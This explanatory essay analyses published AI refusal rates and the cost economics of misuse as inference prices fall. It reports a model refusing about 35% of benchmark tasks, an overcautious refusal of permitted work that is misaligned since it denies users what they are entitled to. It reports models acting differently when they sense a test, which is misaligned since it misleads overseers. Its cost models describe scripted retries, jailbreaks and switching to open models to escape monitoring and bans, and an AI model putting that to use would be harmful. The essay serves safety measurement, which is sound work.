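# Refusal rates as a measure of AI misuse when attempts are nearly free

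## What a refusal rate counts

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an AI model declines. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, commonly publish one with a new release as evidence that the model will give little help to fraudsters, propagandists and would-be attackers. The per-query refusal rate, written r, is measured on a set of harmful test requests, each normally tried once. The leak rate, 1 − r, is the share of those requests that the model answers.

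Neither number depends on how many requests people send. Suppose r is 99%. Someone who sends 1,000 harmful requests can expect about 10 answers, and someone who sends 100,000 can expect about 1,000. The second person ends up with a hundred times as much harmful material, and the model's score is 99% in both cases. More generally, if attackers make A attempts (an attempt is one request to a model in pursuit of a harmful output, successful or not), the expected number of harmful answers is

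A × (1 − r)

and the published score covers only the second factor. To hold the number of answers level while A grows a hundredfold, a developer has to cut the leak rate a hundredfold, which on the usual scale is a move from 99% to 99.99%. If each attempt costs real money or labour, A stays modest and r is a fair guide to the total. But prices are falling: with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company put its newest models on sale for less than the versions before them.

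### How developers produce the number

A developer sends the model a fixed set of prompts that it considers harmful, usually once each, and has a judge mark every response as a refusal or as compliance. The crudest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Human readers judge better, but they are slow and expensive, so for large test sets the judge is usually a classifier, often another language model with grading instructions. OpenAI, for instance, has described an "autograder" that checks, under the label "not_unsafe", that the model did not produce unsafe output.

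The choice of judge changes what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports the developer's tests of that model. Anthropic tried prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages and reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm that the user wanted. This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a response can count as harmless if it steers the user somewhere safe, and a refusal can fail to count if the model goes on to give harmful detail. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading flagged many responses like this for their procedural detail, including some that discouraged drug use, whereas a keyword match would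 probably have marked them as refusals.

These figures are for Fable 5.1 and the models Anthropic compared it with. Programmers use the API to send requests from their own software. Anthropic ran the API test without a system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives a model. The columns of answers per 1,000 are calculated from the rates by subtraction.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
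|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 53 | 99.53% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 37 | 98.54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 33 | 99.20% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 31 | 99.54% | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 29 | – | – |

Anthropic describes the API result for Fable 5.1 as almost two percentage points below that of Opus 5, which makes its leak rate nearly 50% higher. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 leaks less than a tenth as often as it does on the bare API. Someone planning a hundred thousand requests would more likely write a script against the API than type into a website, which is a reason to take the higher API leak rate seriously. But Anthropic ran both tests without some of the safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring, so neither result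 is the leak rate an attacker would actually face.

OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took prompts from difficult real conversations, concentrating on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on its older tests. OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse, it used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models, half of them from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI also runs a test that allows repeated attempts, but the figure that gets quoted is usually an average over single requests.

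In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leak rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The prompts are deliberate attacks, and further safeguards back up the model's own refusals, including classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts, so 8.5% is not the chance that a hacker gets help from a single request. The comparison with Sol may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI's attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak set in the system card specifically to defeat earlier models, so a low score for Sol on that set would partly reflect how the set was made. The same would be true of the cyber figure if those tests were made the same way.

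Nobody can rank the two companies by comparing 94.67% with 91.5%, because the prompts and the judging criteria differ.

### Two denominators

Both companies calculate their refusal rates over test prompts they chose themselves. The relevant denominator for measuring harm is the number of harmful requests that real people send, which nobody knows.

The gap matters because leak rates vary with the subject. On single prompts about child safety, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 on the API responded harmlessly 99.90% of the time, compared with 94.67% across all subjects. It scored lower than Opus 5 overall, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. An overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of subjects in the test set. Misusers' requests therefore leak more often than the overall rate suggests if they mostly ask about drugs, and less often if they mostly seek child abuse material.

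A refusal rate also depends on the form of the request. Anthropic tests whole conversations as well as single prompts. In these, a second Claude model plays a user who follows a specification from the company's policy experts and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. On child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of those conversations on the API. The standard is stricter there, because one lapse fails the whole conversation, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the 99.90%. But real attackers can hold conversations too, and a score built from single prompts doesn't measure how the model responds in them.

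A developer can count only the harmful requests that it recognises in its own traffic. If its detector misses the same well-disguised requests that the model goes on to answer, those requests are left out of the denominator and the measured refusal rate is too high. Intent is also often invisible in a single message. Anthropic's newest test for political manipulation has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, and much of the work in them looks like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, classifying posts and editing copy. The simulated user gradually reveals the deception, although a real user would have no reason to reveal it.

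Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. This was a general audit of behaviour, not a refusal test, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The finding is a reason to doubt that refusal rates measured in tests hold in real use, but it doesn't provide a figure for correcting them.

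A model that refuses every test prompt may still answer some harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the single prompts about child safety. When a model refuses all of n independent prompts, the standard 95% upper limit on the rate at which it answers such prompts is roughly 3/n. With 1,000 prompts that limit is 0.3%, which would still yield 300 answers in 100,000 attempts.

### What the rate is good for

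Developers designed these tests to compare versions of a model and to detect when a new version is worse. An artificial denominator is acceptable for those purposes, because if two models are tested on the same prompts with the same judge, the difference between their scores comes from the models (and from chance), whatever the real traffic looks like. The comparison becomes unreliable if the prompts or judge change between measurements. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It also notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones first released.

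A case from late 2026 strongly supports refusal testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early variant, with the external biological classifiers off, on a set of requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models in that configuration had refused such requests, but this one rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set, and the public release followed on November 17. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault might never have harmed the public. But one of the layers had failed, and counting refusals was enough to expose the failure within weeks.

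The refusal rate has practical advantages that will be hard to match with other measures. It is inexpensive and quick to measure, because a stored set of prompts and an automatic judge need no human subjects and no waiting for harm to occur. Anyone who has the prompts can repeat the test. The rate is also largely under the developer's control. A company can change it by retraining the model, but has little influence over how many attackers there are or what they do with the model's answers. However, the same company usually picks the prompts, and an easy set would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI did the opposite when it replaced tests its models had nearly mastered with harder ones, even though this meant giving up some high scores.

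A model could reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing everything, but it would be useless. Anthropic therefore also reports how often Fable 5.1 refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects (0% on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai), as it did for Opus 5. Outside testers have encountered this problem on a much larger scale. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

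### Harms that depend on volume

How much the missing factor A matters depends on the harm. An attacker seeking instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, and extra attempts matter because they raise the chance of getting it. An influence operation, which is a covert or deceptive effort to sway public opinion or a political outcome, gains almost nothing from a single fake comment. Its operators want thousands of comments, or a steady run of articles under invented names, so a low leak rate over a very large number of attempts could serve them well.

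Influence operations also leave a public record in takedown reports, where AI companies and social media platforms describe abusive networks whose accounts they have removed. OpenAI has issued these reports for two and a half years. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a false think tank to spread geopolitical messages; the Iranian one planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, with influence operations as one of seven areas. Takedown reports often discuss how far the material spread, which analysts can grade on the six-level Breakout Scale. But they can't supply the missing denominator. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most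 notable and novel, so counting them reveals little about how many harmful requests it receives.

There are three types of alternatives to the refusal rate. A volume-aware measure counts harmful outputs, victims or exposures instead of a share of requests. An ecosystem-level measure covers the harm across all the models and platforms an attacker could use, so a developer gets no credit for a refusal that only sends the attacker to a competitor. A cost-imposing measure tracks how much money, time or computation a safeguard makes an attacker spend.

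## How fast the price of an attempt is falling

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for the tokens the model writes than for the tokens a customer sends in. An attempt costs roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. For a given level of ability, the price per token has fallen a lot. The number of tokens used has risen for some kinds of work and fallen for others.

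### The price of a fixed level of ability

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004 a question. That 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, is much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge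 a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall. They took prices from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which gives the bill for running the whole test. To hold quality constant they fitted

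log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches out differences between scores near 0% or 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.67 in natural logs, for example, means a 5.3-fold fall each year, which is their estimate for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). For competition mathematics they got 11.7-fold. For repairing software they got 4.7-fold, but from only 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include a price rise. These estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. That suits the question of misuse, since an attacker would also look for the cheapest model that can do the job.

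Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their own estimate is lower partly because they used the price of running the whole test. Epoch AI used the price per token, which leaves out the many extra tokens that newer "reasoning" models write before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues also included many more models and started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

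*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, with the quality-adjusted list price per token falling about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, and measured capability on a scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. The index averages over all the models on sale, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest. This explains only part of the gap, because the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 also fell by just 37% a year. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but that test was weak because it covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and relied on token counts from a single summer, so it doesn't contradict the 13-fold figure.

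| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Reaching a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, at a fixed score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, averaged over models and adjusted for capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

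The period Zhu studied ends just as some large price cuts begin. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.50. An 80% cut to $1.20 implies a starting price near $6, so the price of output from OpenAI's Luna line fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level in two months.

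The July cut was unusual because it applied to a model already on sale. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable for a similar price. An attacker who wants the savings therefore has to keep switching to new models, each with its own refusal rate.

How long models have had an ability also affects how fast its price falls. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price of the top band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the bottom band fell only 1.7-fold. This fits the slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe. Models have been able to write a passable short comment for years, so the price of one is probably falling slowly. The price of newer skills, such as finding flaws in software, is probably falling much faster.

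### A million short posts

A million posts of 40 tokens each, or about 30 words, take 40 million output tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's price, those tokens cost $20, a tiny fraction of what it would cost to pay people to write the same posts by hand.

OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists some of the company's 2023 models. Companies seldom reprice old models, so the list is a fair guide to what the posts would have cost then. The last column below adds an assumed 200 tokens of instructions per post, which an operator could reduce by asking for many posts in one request.

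| Model | Price per million output tokens | A million posts | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | $60.00 | $2,400 | $8,400 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | $2.00 | $80 | $280 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.40 | $16 | $26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50.00 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

OpenAI's lowest prices have hardly changed in three years, although its cheapest models now write far better. It charges the same $0.40 for GPT-5 nano as for babbage-002, a much weaker text model from 2023. Luna's output is 120 times cheaper than GPT-4's, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could write a 30-word comment too, and using Luna instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo saves $60 on a million posts.

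OpenAI halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results, which lowers the cost of a million posts from GPT-5 nano to $8. But if a model reasons before it writes, the customer also pays for the reasoning, and 400 tokens of it per post would raise Luna's output bill to $220. Either way, short text is nearly free for any operation that can afford even one employee, as it already was in 2023.

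The refusal rates published in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card are for a model whose output costs 100 times as much as Luna's. Someone who writes comments in bulk has little reason to pay for Astra, so Luna's refusal rate would be a better measure of that kind of misuse.

### Long agent runs

An AI agent that works on a problem for an hour uses far more tokens than a comment does. In a December 2025 study published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents search for exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. All the attacks were simulated. An agent running on GPT-5 checked 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws once each, at an average cost of $1.22 per run and $3,476 in total. It found two flaws, at an average cost of $1,738 each. They yielded an average of $1,847 each in simulated money, for an average profit of $109.

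The agent earned nothing on 99.93% of its runs but still made a small profit overall. Those failed runs accounted for most of the cost. A refusal at the first message would have cost much less than a failed search, because the model would have stopped after a few tokens. Xiao and colleagues regard their figure as a rough upper bound, since an attacker could screen out unpromising contracts before paying an agent to examine them.

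They also measured how many tokens a successful exploit takes. The median fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models, so the same number of tokens would produce about 3.4 times as many successful exploits as six months earlier. These figures are approximate, because the caption to their chart gives the overall fall as 65.8% and they estimated tokens from character counts. Any fall in the price per token would lower the cost of an exploit further.

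Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend at the frontier. The cost of running the newest top models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The hardest task that the best model can do is therefore getting more expensive even as the cost of a fixed task falls.

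The best models are also still expensive per token. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's November flagship at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The output price is only a third below GPT-4's in 2023. An agent that wrote half a million tokens would incur $20 in output charges, the price of a million comments from Luna. A thousand such attempts would cost $20,000, not counting input. The price of these attempts still limits how many an attacker can make, so they are not "nearly free."

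### Models on home hardware

These are list prices. Zhu warns that, because of subsidies and strategic pricing, they may be far from the real cost of running the models. Companies could raise them, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA and a leaderboard based on human preferences. Someone with such a card pays for the hardware once and then only for electricity. If the card generated 1,000 tokens a second by running many requests in parallel, it would write the million posts in about 11 hours. No AI company would see the requests or have an account to ban.

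If the lag holds, a refusal by a frontier model keeps an ability away from people with home computers for about a year. The delay may be longer for long and messy tasks, since benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model does them. The price data point in a similar direction. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models were the best value at low and middling prices on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held most of the top scores. Attackers who want bulk text can therefore already use an open-weight model, though those who want the most capable agent probably still need a closed one. These data don't show how many attackers make that switch.

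### What else an attacker has to buy

An influence operation needs accounts to post from and an audience to read the posts. A fraud also needs a way to receive the victims' money, and both need staff. The price series above don't cover any of these.

Researchers can track market prices for fake accounts, but nobody appears to publish comparable data on covertly built audiences or payment channels that tolerate fraud. Staff costs are harder to judge. The agents in the smart-contract study searched without human help, which suggests that some attacks now need less labour per attempt. But people still built the tools and chose which contracts to search, and real thieves would also have had to move the money without getting caught. There is good evidence that one input has become much cheaper, some reason to think that labour has too, and little evidence about the rest.

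Cheaper tokens help an attacker more when tokens make up a larger share of the budget. If a propaganda operation spent $10,000 a month, including $20 on generated posts, a 13-fold fall in model prices would save it about $18 a month, or less than 0.2% of its budget. It could afford to generate far more posts, but it would still need accounts to publish them and people to read them. Xiao and colleagues counted only model charges as costs for the contract-scanning agent. The same 13-fold fall would cut the cost of each find from $1,738 to about $134, making many smaller targets worth attacking.

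## Cost models: when a fixed refusal rate stops deterring

An attacker who is refused loses what they spent on that attempt, plus any penalty the developer can impose. Whether a 99% refusal rate deters them therefore depends on what an attempt costs and how much a harmful answer is worth to them.

### Answers per dollar

The algebra in this part is elementary and doesn't come from a published model. N replaces the earlier A for the number of attempts, which frees A for the price of an account, so the expected number of answers is now N(1 − r). With a fixed budget B and a price of c per attempt, the attacker can afford B/c attempts and expects

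B(1 − r)/c

answers. If c falls to a tenth, the same money buys ten times as many answers, although r hasn't moved. Dividing the budget by the number of answers gives the cost per success:

c/(1 − r)

At r = 99%, an answer costs as much as a hundred attempts on average. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of AI models that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), similarly multiplies the price of one call by the expected number of calls. This calculation applies only when the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next.

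To keep the cost per success constant while prices fall, a developer has to cut the leak rate just as fast. If prices fall g-fold a year, a tenfold cut in the leak rate offsets the decline for log 10 / log g years, or about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year.

| Price fall per year | How long a tenfold cut in the leak rate lasts | Refusal rate in two years that matches 99% today |
|---|---|---|
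| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 4.3 years | 99.65% |
| 5-fold (low end of Gundlach and colleagues) | 17 months | 99.96% |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months | 99.994% |

For simple comments the slow row is probably nearest, since OpenAI's cheapest output costs about what it did in 2023. But a price can be too low to deter anyone even if it has stopped falling. Suppose an answer is worth v to the attacker. The attempts are worth making as long as v exceeds c/(1 − r), so refusals deter only if

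r > 1 − c/v

Suppose v is $0.44, an estimate of what a propagandist pays a person to write one short post. At GPT-4's 2023 price, a 40-token post cost $0.0024 to generate, so the refusal rate would have had to exceed 99.45% to deter the propagandist. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.00002 per post, it would have to exceed 99.995%.

Some attackers need only one answer. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, their chance of getting at least one answer in N independent attempts is 1 − rᴺ. When r is 99%, that chance passes 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459.

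These formulas charge the attacker the same for a refused attempt as for an answered one, which can be badly wrong for long jobs. If an answered attempt costs c₁ and a refused one costs c₀, the cost per success is

c₁ + c₀ × r/(1 − r)

The smart-contract searches that Xiao and colleagues ran cost $1.22 each. If a model refused 99% of such jobs only after doing all the work, each completed search would cost $122. If it refused the same share at the first message, at a cost of one cent per refusal, each completed search would cost $2.21. Prompt refusal makes it cheaper to try again, though that is no reason for a model to do harmful work before refusing.

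### Musser's model of a propaganda office

So far the attacker has paid only for the model. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, added the staff. A propagandist who needs a large number of short posts can pay people to write them, or can have a language model draft them and pay people to check the drafts. If the hourly wage is w and a writer produces L posts an hour, a human-written post costs w/L. A reviewer works α times as fast as a writer, so checking a draft costs w/(αL), and generating it costs IC, the inference cost. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, perhaps after light editing, so each usable post takes 1/p drafts on average. The language model saves money when

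(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Musser put ranges on the inputs and drew 10,000 random combinations from them.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, w | $1.41–$9.53 an hour | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| Posts per hour, L | 5–25 | Press reports on the same operations |
| Review speed-up, α | 2–10 | Programmers using AI coding tools |
| Inference cost, IC | $0.0006–$0.024 a draft | 2023 prices, with a margin for self-run models |

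The wage and quota figures come mostly from reporting on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, and on Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit that expected its staff to write 200 comments a shift. They put the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91. Inference costs so little by comparison that using a model saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a reviewer works than a writer and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If a reviewer works six times as fast, a bit more than one draft in six must be usable.

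Averaged over all the combinations, a model starts to save money when about 25% of its drafts are usable (95% range 12% to 51%). Reviewers' time accounts for roughly 20 of those 25 percentage points, and inference for the rest. When 75% of drafts are usable, costs fall by about two-thirds, or $3 million over ten million posts (range $430,000 to $9.4 million). The saving rises to about 70% for a highly reliable model. Ten million posts is a large but plausible campaign. Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey posted more than that.

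The weakest input is α, whose value Musser took from programming because nobody had measured how fast propagandists review drafts. α also accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the 25% threshold.

### What monitoring can cost a propagandist

A company that sells access to a model through an API can watch for abuse and close accounts. Musser gave each draft a probability λ of triggering a detection, and each detection a penalty P, the cost of getting back in. Unusable drafts count too, because the company sees them as well. The expected cost of a usable post becomes

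(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)/p

Musser set P at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average, and acknowledged that this might be generous. Monitoring hardly matters if it detects less than about 0.1% of drafts. If the propagandist has no other model and 75% of drafts are usable, paying human writers becomes cheaper once monitoring catches about 4% of drafts (95% range 0.9% to 12%).

Open-weight models change this result a great deal. Suppose the monitored model's drafts are usable at a rate p₁ and an open model's at a lower rate p₂. The propagandist stays with the monitored model only while

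Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Once monitoring makes a monitored model more expensive to use than an open one, the propagandist switches to the open model, and better monitoring adds no further cost. Musser found that when both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one performs 90% as well, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. The propagandist would switch at a detection rate of roughly 0.2%.

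Musser also reports a maximum of $740,000, with a 95% range up to $3.0 million, for a smaller gap of 75% against 70%. That figure looks like a mistake. Monitoring can add at most the difference between the two models' costs, which for n posts is n(w/(αL) + IC)(1/p₂ − 1/p₁). For ten million posts, this is about $96,000 at the average inputs, and about $930,000 even at the most expensive inputs in Musser's ranges. The corrected figure strengthens the conclusion, since monitoring would add about one cent per post at the average inputs.

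Small operations may still prefer the API, because an open model takes some setup. If fine-tuning an open model costs $600 and makes it as good as the monitored one, switching pays off after roughly 130,000 posts at a detection rate of 0.1%. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would take about 410 million posts to pay off. Musser also doubts that propagandists always look for the cheapest option. Some may give up on language models after one refusal or ban, and refusals would deter them more than any cost model predicts.

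### When a script reads the refusals

Musser treats a refusal as one more unusable draft, so training a model to refuse lowers p, the share of drafts that are usable. A typical propaganda operation saves money only if at least 25% of drafts are usable. If this account were complete, a model that refused more than about three-quarters of requests would be worthless to such an operation, and a 99% refusal rate would be far higher than needed to deter it.

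This result depends on a person reading each refusal. A script could discard them instead and resend the request until an answer came back. In that case refusals multiply only the inference cost. This variant isn't in Musser's paper:

(w/(αL) + IC/(1 − r))/p

where p is now the usable share of the answers, leaving out refusals. Take w/L = $0.44, α = 6, p = 1, r = 99% and IC = $0.0024, the GPT-4 price. Checking the answer costs about 7 cents and generating it costs 24 cents, so a post costs about $0.31 and the language model already beats the human writer. After a 13-fold price fall a post costs about $0.09.

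| Who discards the refusals | Cost per post at $0.0024 an attempt | After a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | $7.57 | $7.35 |
| A script | $0.31 | $0.09 |
| (Human-written post, for comparison) | $0.44 | $0.44 |

If the propagandist uses a script, human writers become cheaper again only when the refusal rate reaches 99.35% at the old price, or 99.95% at the new one. Further price falls would save the propagandist less than two cents a post, because the reviewer must still be paid 7 cents.

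Refusals also make an attacker's costs more sensitive to the price of AI. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) shows that, for content in general, this sensitivity equals AI's share of the cost. In this example, a 99% refusal rate raises inference from about 3% of the cost of a post to 77%, because the attacker has to buy much more of it, and inference is the input whose price is falling fastest.

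The script has to be fairly accurate. At r = 99% the model returns 99 refusals for every answer, and if the script mistakes 5% of them for answers, about five useless texts reach the reviewer along with the good one. If each takes the full 7 cents to review, the cost rises from $0.31 to about $0.68, which is more than a human writer charges. The actual increase would be smaller, because a person can dismiss a refusal at a glance and models often refuse in stock phrases that a simple keyword filter would catch. But bland, evasive answers would be harder to filter than stock refusals and would waste more of the reviewers' time.

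Some operators apparently don't review anything. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that in 2023 posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message as if it were a comment. An operation like that has no reviewing cost, so its cost per post is IC/(1 − r).

### Adding the cost of a ban

Refusals can go on deterring if each attempt puts something at risk besides the price of inference. The simplest case is a ban. Suppose that each attempt, answered or not, has a probability d of losing the attacker an account worth A. The expected cost of an attempt is then c + dA, and the cost per success is

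(c + dA)/(1 − r)

This cost model combines Musser's penalty term, Pλ, with automatic retries. If each attempt costs $0.0001 (c) and has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d), a new account costs $1 (A), and the refusal rate is 99% (r), then an answer costs about $5. An answer takes 100 attempts on average and an account lasts 20, so the attacker uses about five accounts per answer.

Either safeguard alone would leave an answer far cheaper, at one cent with only refusals or five cents with only bans. Their effects multiply because refusals force the attacker to make more attempts and every attempt risks an account. A 13-fold fall in the price of inference lowers the $5 cost per success by only about one cent. The refusal rate therefore still matters in this case. A tenfold cut in the leak rate raises the cost per success to about $50, and cheaper tokens barely reduce that figure.

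Even rare bans can deter misuse. In the propaganda example, with $1 accounts and negligible inference costs, losing an account once in about 270 attempts is enough to make human writers cheaper. But bans deter little if accounts are too cheap to replace. If new ones cost a cent, the $5 answer costs six cents. Identity checks raise A and better detection raises d, and a developer can usually change either of these more than the price of tokens. Waiting times or compulsory computation would appear in the formula in the same place as dA.

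The open-model ceiling applies here too, because nobody has to pay $5 for a comment that an open model will write. If an open model's drafts are usable 70% of the time, each post costs about 11 cents, assuming the GPT-4 price and the same reviewers. The $5 cost therefore deters misuse mainly where the monitored model can do something that open models can't.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring these costs in time instead of money. A developer gives a set of harmful requests to a red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, and records how many they get answered per hour of effort. Constant bans would leave the testers less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The amount added depends on how long a separate team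 takes to get around the identity checks.

The developer then compares the effort with an estimate of how much time attackers would be willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Treating willingness to pay as a distribution improves on the single value v used above, because real attackers don't all stop at the same price. Raising the cost per success from one cent to $5 might stop most comment spammers but hardly any serious would-be poisoners. The estimate of attackers' willingness is the least reliable part of the method, since it rests partly on experts' judgement.

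### If attempts aren't independent

All of this assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. A measured refusal rate of 99% doesn't establish that. The model might answer every request one time in a hundred, or it might always answer one particular request in a hundred and always refuse the others. In the second case, resending a refused request wastes money, and the attacker has to change it.

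An attacker may also find a universal jailbreak, a procedure that turns any harmful question into one the model will answer. If the search costs F and the jailbreak then works n times before the developer fixes it, each answer costs F/n + c. This formula doesn't include the refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts, but it does depend on how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak, since a faster fix lowers n. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks and pays for reports of them, even buying them on black markets if they get cheap enough for a novice.

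Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what independence implies for layered defences against cyberattacks. In slightly changed notation, suppose that an attempt must get past k layers, each of which fails with probability f. One attempt succeeds with probability fᵏ, and at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − fᵏ)ᴺ

The defender need only add layers in proportion to the logarithm of N to keep this probability fixed. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the risk from five attempts to about one in a thousand. Three more such layers, or a single new layer that stopped 92% of what reached it, would hold the risk at that level for 13 times as many attempts. This is the most hopeful result for developers in the cost literature, because it means an exponential rise in attempts need not overwhelm a defence that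 improves steadily.

However, the formula holds only if the layers fail independently. A request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool a classifier trained on similar examples, and then a second layer adds much less than the formula implies. The attempts must also be independent, and if they aren't, the error can go in either direction. Lohn notes that when attackers repeat the same technique, defences that hold once usually hold every time, so a million identical attempts may achieve no more than one.

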